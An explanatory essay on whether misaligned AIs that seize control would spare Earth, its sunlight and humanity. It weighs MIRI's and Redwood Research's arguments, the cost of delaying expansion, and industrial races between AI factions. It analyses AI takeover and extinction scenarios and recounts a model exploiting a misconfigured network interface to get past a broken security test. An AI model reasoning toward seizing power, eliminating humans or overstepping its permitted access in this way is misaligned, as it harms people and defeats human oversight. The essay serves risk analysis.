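# Whether Competing Superintelligences Would Leave Earth and Sunlight to Humanity

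## The question and the quantities it turns on

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet. People who expect that somebody will have long disagreed about what would happen to Earth if such a system were no longer under human control, and part of the disagreement is about how much Earth's small size matters. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The rest goes into space, where a capable enough AI could collect it. Some argue that even an AI that cared nothing for people would therefore not need their planet, because almost everything it could use is elsewhere.

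Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes this argument to "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed quickly. His 2024 MIRI essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, rejects it because a superintelligence would not give up even a trivial share of its resources unless it wanted to. Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk, responded to a similar post, Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by arguing that even a faint preference for human survival might be enough, since sparing humanity would take so few resources.

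That exchange is mostly about what an AI would want, but competition raises a separate problem. An AI can tolerate a little waste or delay if it has no competitors, but if it does, the same delay might let one of them overtake it. The answer for one superintelligence might therefore be wrong for several.

The question matters only if humans have lost control of AI. An AI that followed its owners' instructions would leave Earth alone if they told it to, no matter how much it could gain by mining the planet. The worry is about misaligned AI, whose aims conflict with what its developers or humanity want. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt uses "takeover" to mean misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than by buying it from humans in deals that the AIs largely honour. The imagined cases that follow, from a lone AI to a war between AIs, all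 assume that humans no longer control the AIs. The historical cases, about hunting, land and Antarctica, concern what human competitors did with things they were able to take.

### Why there might be several

The competitors in these scenarios are AI factions. A faction is one AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that competes with others for resources. It could be a million copies of a single model or several allied models from different companies, so the number of factions can differ from the number of models.

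Several companies now build models of similar strength. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were the top two on the index when Hong tested them on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, so these systems are still far from superintelligence.

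Models that anyone can download are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. As of December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to their best unreleased models could be larger. Still, anyone with the hardware can run and modify downloadable models, so the possible factions extend well beyond a few companies.

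A race that is close today may not stay close. A three-month lead is short if AI improves slowly but might be decisive if an AI is rapidly improving itself. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book on AI risk with Yudkowsky, did not expect drawn-out fights over resources. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he attributed his disagreement with Christiano to how hard each thought it would be for a single AI to gain an advantage that ends such fights quickly. Nobody has settled that question, and several superintelligences remain a real possibility but not a prediction.

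### How much of the solar system Earth amounts to

The astronomical figures come from the IAU's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015), in which the International Astronomical Union fixed standard values for the Sun and planets. The Sun radiates 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts (a 1 followed by 26 zeros, times 3.828). At Earth's distance, 1,361 watts cross each square metre that faces the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of about 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and multiplying the two gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of intercepted sunlight. That is one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, the same fraction that Yudkowsky and Soares use in the online supplement to their book, *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*

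NASA puts the average sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere at 340 watts per square metre, a quarter of the figure above because a globe has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun. Clouds and other bright surfaces reflect 29 percent of this light, and Earth absorbs the remaining 71 percent, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

Human industry uses very little power compared with this. World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), which is an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. Human bodies need far less. MIRI gives 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people. The 800-gigawatt figure appears often in the debate and is easy to misread, because it covers only the energy that bodies burn. It leaves out the light that crops need, heating, clean air and everything else that keeps people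 alive.

| Quantity | Amount | Share of the Sun's total |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | all of it |
| Sunlight Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| Sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts | 1 part in 3.1 billion |
| Human energy use in 2025 | about 2 × 10¹³ watts | 1 part in 20 trillion |
| Energy burned by 8 billion human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ watts | 1 part in 480 trillion |
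| Earth's mass | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kilograms | 3 parts in a million |

An AI short of building material would have more use for Earth than an AI short of energy. Earth's mass, as a fraction of the Sun's, is more than 6,000 times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, and the Sun's matter is very hard to get at. But an AI that needed material could also look elsewhere, since Jupiter alone has 318 times Earth's mass by the IAU constants.

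Reaching the top row of the table requires a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. (Older writing often calls this a Dyson sphere or shell.) An AI that takes over Earth starts with roughly what humans have now. How fast it can build a swarm depends on its doubling time, the time an automated economy needs to double its stock of machines and factories. World energy supply grew by 1.7 percent in 2025, and at that rate it would double in about 41 years. Estimated doubling times for economies without human workers are much shorter.

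If energy use grows in step with the machines, it would take about thirteen doublings from today's level to match the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and about forty-four in total to match the Sun's whole output, whatever the doubling time. The one-in-two-billion figure applies to the end of that growth. Near the start, the AI's mines, factories and power plants would all be on Earth, unless it moved into space early.

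Waste heat makes those early doublings dangerous for whatever lives nearby. Used energy ends up as heat, which a planet can shed only by radiating it to space. The think tank Ember points out in the Energy Institute review that two-thirds of today's energy supply is lost as heat before it does anything useful. Nearly all of the remaining third becomes heat soon afterwards. The total is now about one part in 6,500 of the sunlight Earth absorbs, so an industry 6,500 times larger that ran on fuel would release as much heat on Earth as the Sun delivers.

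### Absolute and relative cost

The claim that an AI would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth can mean two things, which differ when there are rivals. The absolute loss is the share of all the resources an AI could ever obtain that it gives up by sparing Earth. The relative loss is how far an AI faction that spares Earth falls behind rivals that do not.

Suppose two factions own 1,000 factories each and double their stock every year. One stops building for a month at the start to avoid wrecking Earth, while the other carries on. A year later, the faction that carried on has 2,000 factories and the one that paused has about 1,890. However long both go on doubling, the faction that paused will own 48.6 percent of the factories instead of 50. If the two eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to their size, it will get 1.4 percent of the total less than it would have without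 the pause. If the factories doubled every month rather than every year, it would end up with only a third. An AI without rivals would lose almost nothing by pausing for a month, since almost all of what it could reach would still be there afterward.

The proportional split is an assumption. A faction with a modest lead might use it to take everything, which would make the loss from the month far larger, or good defences might let the smaller faction keep whatever it already holds. But the example captures the point Christiano made under *But why would the AI kill us?* that a couple of days' extra speed gains a society hardly anything in the long run but can give one actor within it a much larger share.

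Rivalry does not magnify every small loss in this way. A faction that controls half of a finished Dyson swarm and lets Earth have its light gives up about one part in a billion of its own supply, and a rival that took the light would gain about as much. That difference is negligible unless the two are so evenly matched that a slight edge could decide a fight. A small loss can also become a large one by compounding, as the month's delay does, though neither faction loses ground to the other if both stop for the month.

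Even if sparing Earth required no sacrifice, one faction's restraint might not save it. Economists call a resource open access when anyone may take it and nobody can exclude others. If Earth were open access after a takeover, another faction could move in when one held back, so saving it would also take an agreement between factions or someone to guard it. Redwood Research's notes describe a version of this in which some AIs have no interest in rapid industrial expansion, but the expansion goes ahead anyway if others with some power want it, unless the AIs coordinate or somebody actively fights it.

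### What would count as sparing Earth

People who ask whether AIs would "leave us alone" may be asking whether some humans would survive, whether Earth would stay habitable, or whether humanity would keep Earth and its sunlight as its own. The debate often conflates these outcomes, but an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

Survival alone would take the fewest resources. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while it housed people in a shelter, or scanned their brains and ran them as software. Redwood Research roughly estimates that keeping humans only as software would take perhaps a trillionth of the resources the AIs would ultimately command. Keeping living bodies would take more, and preserving Earth would take more again, though probably still less than a billionth. These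 are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the whole subject very speculative, but the ordering seems more reliable than the numbers.

Even bare survival would be harder without Earth. In the forum discussion of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one commenter observed that in an economy that was dismantling the planet, oxygen, food and a protected environment would no longer be freely available, and someone would have to manufacture them. An AI willing to pay a dollar for a person's life would not pay for a space habitat, so on this view an AI that cared slightly about people might still let them die.

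A habitable Earth, with oceans, a stable climate and daylight, requires far more energy than human bodies do. Those bodies burn 800 gigawatts, and the sunlight Earth intercepts is about 200,000 times that. Anyone who cites the 800 gigawatts to show how little energy an AI would give up by sparing humanity is counting only what human bodies use and leaving out the sunlight that keeps the planet habitable.

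For Earth to remain humanity's own, humans would have to control it as well as live on it, but this need not take any more sunlight than keeping it habitable. One participant in the same forum discussion expected humans to end up as pets at best, perhaps with great freedom in their private lives but no say in where civilisation goes. Another thought humanity's claim was stronger than a beggar's, because people would be asking to keep something they already have. That argument has some force among parties who recognise each other's property, but it is uncertain whether AIs would recognise human property.

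Leaving humans in control of Earth would also carry a risk for an AI, beyond the energy it would give up. Humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and *But why would the AI kill us?*, by Soares, gives this as a reason for an AI to get rid of people even if it has no use for their atoms. One participant in that discussion answered that an AI could post several AI guards over every human using few resources. That may well be right, and it would remove this motive for killing people. But humans would then live under permanent guard and build only what the guards allowed, so they would survive without keeping Earth as their own.

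## One AI with no rivals: whether a tiny cost would be paid

Suppose a single misaligned AI has taken over and holds all the power on Earth. Nobody can overtake it, so it can move slowly, and anything it gives up for Earth's sake leaves it with fewer resources but doesn't put it behind a rival. Both sides of the debate agree that this loss would be tiny, but they disagree about whether the AI would have any reason to accept it.

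### Wealth without a motive

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* starts by calculating how much sunlight an AI would give up by sparing Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, or about one part in two billion. An AI that enclosed the Sun in collectors and left a hole for Earth would lose that share of the Sun's energy. In September 2024, when Yudkowsky made the argument, he put the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, at $170 billion. The same share of that is $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but he does not give it to everyone who points this out. Yudkowsky's point is that whether Arnault spends the $77 depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on how rich he is.

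One objection to the analogy is that Arnault gives money to charity. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this, and he calls the analogy a narrow one. If Arnault gave $77 to one random thing after another, he would run out of money before he had funded three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things he could fund. An AI that chose what to spare in this way would be unlikely to choose Earth. But Earth would not be a random candidate, because humans would have built the AI. Christiano, in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, sees many ways for a mind to end up caring slightly, for good or ill, about the civilisation that created it.

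The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, makes the same case with simpler examples. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would take almost no effort, but hardly anyone does it, and hardly anyone puts out sugar for the nearest anthill. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would spare the 800 gigawatts that human bodies burn only if it preferred doing so to every other use of that power.

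That test is a little too strict. An AI with a whole star's output would power its favourite projects first, so leaving sunlight to humans would only have to matter more to it than the least valuable project it still had energy for. This makes no difference if every extra gigawatt is worth as much to the AI as the last one, but if it is running out of good uses for energy, a weaker preference for leaving humans the sunlight would be enough.

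### Whether humans could pay their way

Some people expect humans to buy their sunlight by trading with the AI. They cite comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's result that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky gives an example. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of those batches. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

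Both countries are better off, but only compared with not trading. Ricardo's result assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and that its people survive. Suppose instead that both countries fed their workers from one limited supply of grain. Sylvanians spend 45 hours making their 45 hot dogs, and Freedonians could make the same number in 27. If Freedonia could take all the grain without a fight, it would do better to feed its own workers than to trade with Sylvania's.

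Yudkowsky uses horses as a real-world example. They could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work often no longer paid for their hay, and owners sent them to glue factories. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses are still around because some people enjoy having them.

Humans would therefore earn their sunlight only if they could use it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with it. That would be strange if the AI were far better than them at nearly everything. The argument assumes that the AI could take the light with little effort. If humans could still do serious damage, the AI might lose less by leaving them some light than by fighting them, but then it would not yet hold all the power.

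### Why an AI might want all the light

An AI that was content with a few gigawatts might leave Earth alone even if it didn't care about Earth. Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to count on this. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies also train AIs to solve hard problems, and that training rewards persistence.

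His example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. In a security test, OpenAI asked it to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a bug had stopped the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found a badly configured control interface, which it used to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the hidden text.

This shows persistence, but o1's task had an end, which it reached. A system can work tirelessly towards a goal that has an upper limit. Yudkowsky gives more technical arguments for expecting goals with no upper limit. An AI with a modest goal might still build a tireless successor, because the successor would achieve that goal too. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred jumbled goals, more energy could probably always serve at least one of them slightly better. One such goal would be reason enough to enclose the whole Sun. Whether training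 produces such goals is an open question, and o1's behaviour doesn't settle it.

The argument from the AI in the woods depends on somebody being left to build another AI, which would no longer be the case once one AI ruled alone. We can still infer from it that the ruling AI would probably want more than a solar panel, since an AI content with one would have been unlikely to take over the world. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt allows that an AI in power might dislike change and not want a fast industrial expansion. He doesn't think this helps much, because humans could die as a side effect of whatever else it did.

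### What a delay would cost

The AI would lose more by leaving Earth intact than by leaving a gap in its solar collectors. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that the AI starts out on Earth, where it could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes bound for other stars. Holding back would delay its expansion, and during that delay some galaxies would move permanently out of reach.

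*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives the figures for calculating this loss from delay. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so nothing we send out can ever catch the most distant galaxies. The reachable universe, the region a civilisation could still get to at the speed of light, has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and holds about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. Slower ships can reach fewer galaxies, but the proportion they lose by waiting is nearly the same at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light.

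| Delay before expanding | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 part in 1 billion |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 |

These numbers fit the estimates of people who think an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity. In his 2023 reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. He put the resources it could gain by killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the total. Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes, which are undated but refer to the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, put the delay from keeping people alive at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the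 resources they would eventually command. On Ord's figures, even a full year's delay loses only a fifth of a billionth, so the arithmetic holds up. But the month is a guess, and neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives it from a model of how the AI's industry would grow.

For an AI that plans to leave the Solar System, the delay matters far more than the sunlight. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars. By waiting a month, the AI would give up the equivalent of about 17 billion of them, compared with half a billionth of one for leaving Earth its light. Sunlight still gets most of the attention in this debate, perhaps because it is easier to picture.

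The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) drew the same contrast between a vast loss and a tiny fraction much earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*. He calculated that every second's delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. Yet he concluded that people who want to maximise the number of good lives should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. That implies that a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the potential total, and a month's delay less than one part in 12 billion.

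Bostrom was writing about human choices, but an AI that wanted as many resources as possible, and didn't mind when it got them, would face the same trade-off between delay and risk. If sparing humans raised its chance of losing everything by more than one in 60 billion, it would expect to lose more from the added risk than from a month's delay. Christiano expects that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. But a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would still mean an expected loss sixty times as large as the loss from the delay, so an AI without rivals might have more reason to worry about humans than about the delay.

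The AI also has to be patient. If it discounted the future by 3 percent a year, as a human investor might, it would lose a quarter of a percent of everything it valued by waiting a month, about 150 million times Ord's figure. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons a small wish to keep humans alive might not be enough, though he adds that an impatient AI would be less interested in a slow takeover and more willing to make deals with humans.

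### Keeping people without keeping Earth

The AI would give up less by sheltering people or uploading them (scanning their brains and running them as software) than by preserving Earth, because it would have to hold back its industry only until everyone was inside or scanned. To keep Earth habitable, it would have to restrain its industry for as long as that industry stayed on the planet, or move it into space sooner than it otherwise would.

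On Ord's figures, a delay of about two days would lose an AI a trillionth of all resources, the share that Greenblatt guessed for uploads in his Redwood Research notes. A delay of five years would lose it a billionth, which Greenblatt set as the ceiling for preserving Earth. Upkeep afterwards would add very little, since an AI with billions of galaxies could power one planet, or one very large shelter, indefinitely.

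So an AI that wanted only to prevent human extinction would have no reason to do more than shelter people or scan them. Earth would survive only if the AI also valued the planet itself or cared what people wanted, since most people would presumably want to stay.

### Where a little care might come from

The size of the universe gives an AI no reason to spare Earth, as Yudkowsky says, but it makes even a faint concern for people sufficient. Yudkowsky asks why the Solar System would need to be large if somebody could make an AI care about people, since a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth would power everyone's body. Size matters when the AI cares only faintly, because it determines what share of its resources the AI would give up. If the AI could never leave Earth, keeping the planet habitable might take a large part of everything it would ever have. If it can reach 20 billion galaxies,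 holding back for a month would lose it one part in 60 billion of that total.

Christiano argues in the same discussion that weak reasons are common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and even on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks that when so few resources are involved, even a slight wish to keep humans or to be rid of them would decide the outcome.

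Such a preference could come from training. Developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people like, so some concern for people might survive in a system that was misaligned overall. Christiano expects preferences to form messily, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all.

Another possible reason for the AI to keep humans alive is that it might one day meet an alien civilisation that would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. On some views, the possible partners include humans in other branches of the universe who kept control of their AIs.

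The AI might also be unsure whether it was in the real world. Christiano suggests that a civilisation could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and give resources to the ones that behave kindly. For a reward of a billionth of a universe, an AI that valued the reward as much as resources of its own would accept a month's delay if it thought the chance of being in such a simulation was above about one in 60. The AI might think the chance is lower, and Greenblatt admits it is unclear how these simulations would work out. He also notes that other civilisations may have better uses for their resources, and that the AI would have to care about such bargains. Still, he thinks it very likely that someone with power somewhere would care about human survival.

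Soares is much less impressed by these ideas and calls one of them, a form of cooperation with distant agents who reason alike, "mumbojumbo". He does find it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he says that people who ask why an AI wouldn't just leave us alone are not asking whether we might end up in an alien zoo.

### Whether a little care would be enough

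Soares's main answer in *But why would the AI kill us?* is that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which is to give an AI the aims its developers intend. He means care that lasts after the AI has become extremely capable and has reflected on what it wants.

Soares and Yudkowsky give their reasons in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI's preferences would affect one another. Someone who loves nature may still want to rid it of the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked having humans around might want to change them too. Even a wish for free people to get what they want could be fulfilled in many ways. The AI might grant every request, including one to end the world. It might digitise everyone and leave them under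 the control of whichever person first took over the simulation. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate how few ways of caring about humans would turn out well for them, and they expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

This is a better argument against a good future for humans than against their survival. In several of the examples, people are still alive, at least for a while, in conditions they would hate. Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he does not count it as survival if the AI replaces people with an improved copy. Part of their disagreement is therefore about what counts as survival. The rest is about how likely an AI is to care about people in a way they would welcome,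 which can't be tested yet because no superintelligence exists. Christiano could see putting the chance that an AI cares a little as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

Another difficulty is that "tiny" is ambiguous. An AI may be willing to spend a tiny share of whatever it has on humans, or it may value them at a fixed amount that is tiny next to the universe. As an example of an AI that would slow its expansion to avoid killing people, a commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes imagined one that counts each human killed as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, killing all eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. By Ord's figures, the reachable universe shrinks by at least 6,000 stars' worth every second, so the AI would delay its expansion by about twenty minutes to avoid killing everyone. For it to wait a month,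 it would have to value each human life around 2,000 times as much.

Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind an AI willing to spend a share of its resources, and their argument works for such an AI. People often spend this way, giving more to a cause as they get richer, but it is much less clear that an AI would.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25 percent chance of human extinction, and he expects about half of the people now alive to die. By extinction he means every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. He also counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into someone else without their informed consent, or uploads them when they would object on reflection.

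| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, extinction included |
| AIs that want to kill people or do something as bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion has not already caused extinction | about 25% of people expected to die, on the same condition |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people expected to die, extinction included |

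Greenblatt bases his estimate for industrial expansion on the argument about small preferences. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a small motive fails anyway, because the AIs are impatient, never get round to acting on it, or are racing each other. Christiano also makes an exception for racing AIs. Together these estimates leave about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt then adjusts for a roughly 30 percent chance that the AIs care enough to devote over a thousandth of their resources to humans, and for the possibility that they don't want to expand quickly. These adjustments bring the chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people down to about 25 percent.

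Small motives would do much less to prevent deaths from the other two causes. An AI that was not yet secure might kill people to improve its odds of winning, and a slight fondness for them would rarely outweigh that. Once one AI holds all the power, any such deaths would already have happened, so the figures for industrial expansion are more relevant.

All of these numbers are judgments. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, and the result depends almost entirely on the 85 percent chance that an AI would care at least a little. The commenter who proposed the AI with a price on each life thought the argument's structure was reasonable but put that chance at only 10 to 15 percent. Using that figure instead of Greenblatt's lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70 percent to about 10. Opinions can also change a lot without new evidence. One participant in the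 2023 discussion first gave a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later lowered it to about 20.

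## Two AI factions racing to build industry on Earth

An AI without rivals could stop building for a month and lose only one part in 60 billion of what it could ever reach. Christiano thinks a contest between AIs would be far more dangerous for people. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he noted that a few days' extra speed can win one actor a much larger share of the total. He called conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of an AI that doesn't care about people at all killing them incidentally while gathering resources.

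In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also makes an exception for an industrial race, but a more guarded one. It applies only if the AIs cannot coordinate and keeping humans alive would take a substantial fraction of the resources of any AI that tried it.

Suppose two misaligned factions each hold half of the world's industry after a takeover. Neither can destroy the other yet, and both want to expand. Building at full speed would ruin the places where people live, and a faction that took care to avoid this would build somewhat more slowly. How much that faction loses depends on how quickly factories can multiply.

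### How fast factories could multiply

Industry grows slowly today partly because factories need workers, which they can't produce. If AI could do the thinking and robots the physical work, factories could produce everything that new factories need, including workers.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated the speed of this process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect it to begin with AI directing human workers. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better organisation might triple what firms produce, and people leaving office jobs might double the number of manual workers, raising output about tenfold in total. A faction in a race would have a selfish reason to keep human workers alive during this stage, but only until robots could do the work better.

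Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robots' first doubling time in two ways. One is to calculate how long a factory takes to produce new equipment worth as much as the factory itself. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to nearly half of their physical capital, so at that pace they would need about two years to duplicate it. This ignores the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half of the total. But automated factories could run day and night, and AI management might make them two to four times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a year or less.

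The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and matched the best human workers would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, which would pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of its factory, because the factory makes robots for years. Robots that doubled their numbers every few months would need new factories just as often, and building quickly is expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the price.

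Their note gives the first doubling time as around a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Either would be far shorter than the 41 years world energy supply would take to double at its 2025 growth rate.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the record of other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. They use animals to estimate an upper limit on speed. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, which suggests to them that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is loose because a fruit fly eats material that other living things have already made, whereas a robot economy would have to start with ore and rock.

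### A calculation from the whole supply chain

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list each industry's buildings and machines. He then looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if they reinvested everything they produced.

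The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to solve this problem. In its basic form, the calculation is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the yearly output of each industry. A gives the materials and services that the industries use up for each dollar of output, D gives the capital that wears out, and K gives the capital they need to have in place. Whatever they don't spend on materials or replacements becomes new capital, and g is the rate at which the whole economy grows. The solution is the largest g that lets every industry supply what the others need.

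Suppose an economy has a single industry, and each dollar of its yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of machinery. That leaves 40 cents to invest in more machinery. If the industry needs 50 cents of machinery to produce each dollar of yearly output, its machinery grows at a rate of 80 percent a year and doubles in a little over ten months.

Binder estimates that the American economy of 2017 would double about once a year if robots and computers replaced its workers. He assumes that machines can do every job needed to make more machines and that factories run longer hours than today's, but he adds no other new technology. If the owners reinvested only half of their output, a doubling would take 20 months.

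The methods in those tables suit human workers and wages. An economy without people could do without offices and payroll departments and use cheap machines that wear out quickly, because by the time they failed they would be a tiny part of a much larger stock. It could also go back to older production methods, some from 1947, that used more labour and less machinery. With such changes, his central estimate falls to between four and eight months.

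These figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. A faction that took over today's economy would want mines and machine tools but inherit shops and offices. Binder finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

### Building delays and scarce chips

A half-built factory produces nothing, so construction time slows growth. Suppose each unit of capital can make k units of new capital a year, and new capital takes L years to come into use. The growth rate g then satisfies

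g = k × e^(−gL)

If k is 1, capital doubles in 8.3 months with no delay and in 10.2 months with a three-month delay. If the machines are ten times as productive, it doubles in 25 days with no delay, but still takes 66 days with the three-month delay.

Construction delays therefore matter little at one doubling a year, and in Binder's calculation the economy still doubles in well under two years. But at one doubling a week, a three-month delay would mean that each machine had to produce about 300,000 times its own value every year. Weekly doubling is plausible only if robots can build a new factory and start it up within days or weeks. This is why the last stage in Forethought's account relies on very small machines, which are quicker to build.

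Computer chips might be a tighter limit than steel or concrete. Some critics doubt that chipmakers could double production of advanced chips every year with present technology, even with far more money, because the industry is complex and its lead times are long. Binder answers that chips would be a small part of the economy's capital, and that producers could make up for long lead times by expanding more. In his model, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the growth rate.

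That only partly answers the objection, because a machine may be unavailable for two years, not just expensive. The number of chips the economy would need is also unclear, because estimates of the computing power that matches a human brain span four orders of magnitude. The shortage might not appear at the first doubling but could still slow the fourth or fifth.

Most economists expect much slower growth than this. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. An economy growing at 4.5 percent a year doubles in about 16 years. But they are forecasting the GDP of advanced economies over a fixed period, while Binder is calculating how fast machines could make more machines once nobody needs human workers. AIs that had already taken over would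 also not need customers for what they built. Both estimates could be right if full automation is more than 15 years away.

None of these estimates has been tested against a real automated economy, and Davidson, Hadshar and Binder all rely on American data about human-run factories. A first doubling time of a year or two seems a reasonable working figure, but an estimate of one week is much more speculative.

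### What it costs to start late

Suppose two factions start at the same size and both double in size every T, but one stops growing for a time d while the other continues. The delayed faction will then be 2^(−d/T) times the size of its rival. A month's delay is a twelfth of a doubling if the factions double every year, but more than four doublings if they double every week.

| Doubling time | How far behind after losing a day | How far behind after losing a month | Final share after losing a month |
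|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.1% | 2.8% | 49.3% |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 5.6% | 48.6% |
| 6 months | 0.4% | 11% | 47.1% |
| 1 month | 2% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 week | 9% | 95% | 5% |

The last column again assumes an equal start and an eventual split in proportion to size.

Even the smaller losses in this table are much larger than an AI that cared only faintly about people would accept. An AI without rivals that was willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people could wait five years. With an equal rival and a one-year doubling time, the same AI could wait only about a tenth of a second. Even an AI willing to give up a thousandth of its resources could wait only one day in that race.

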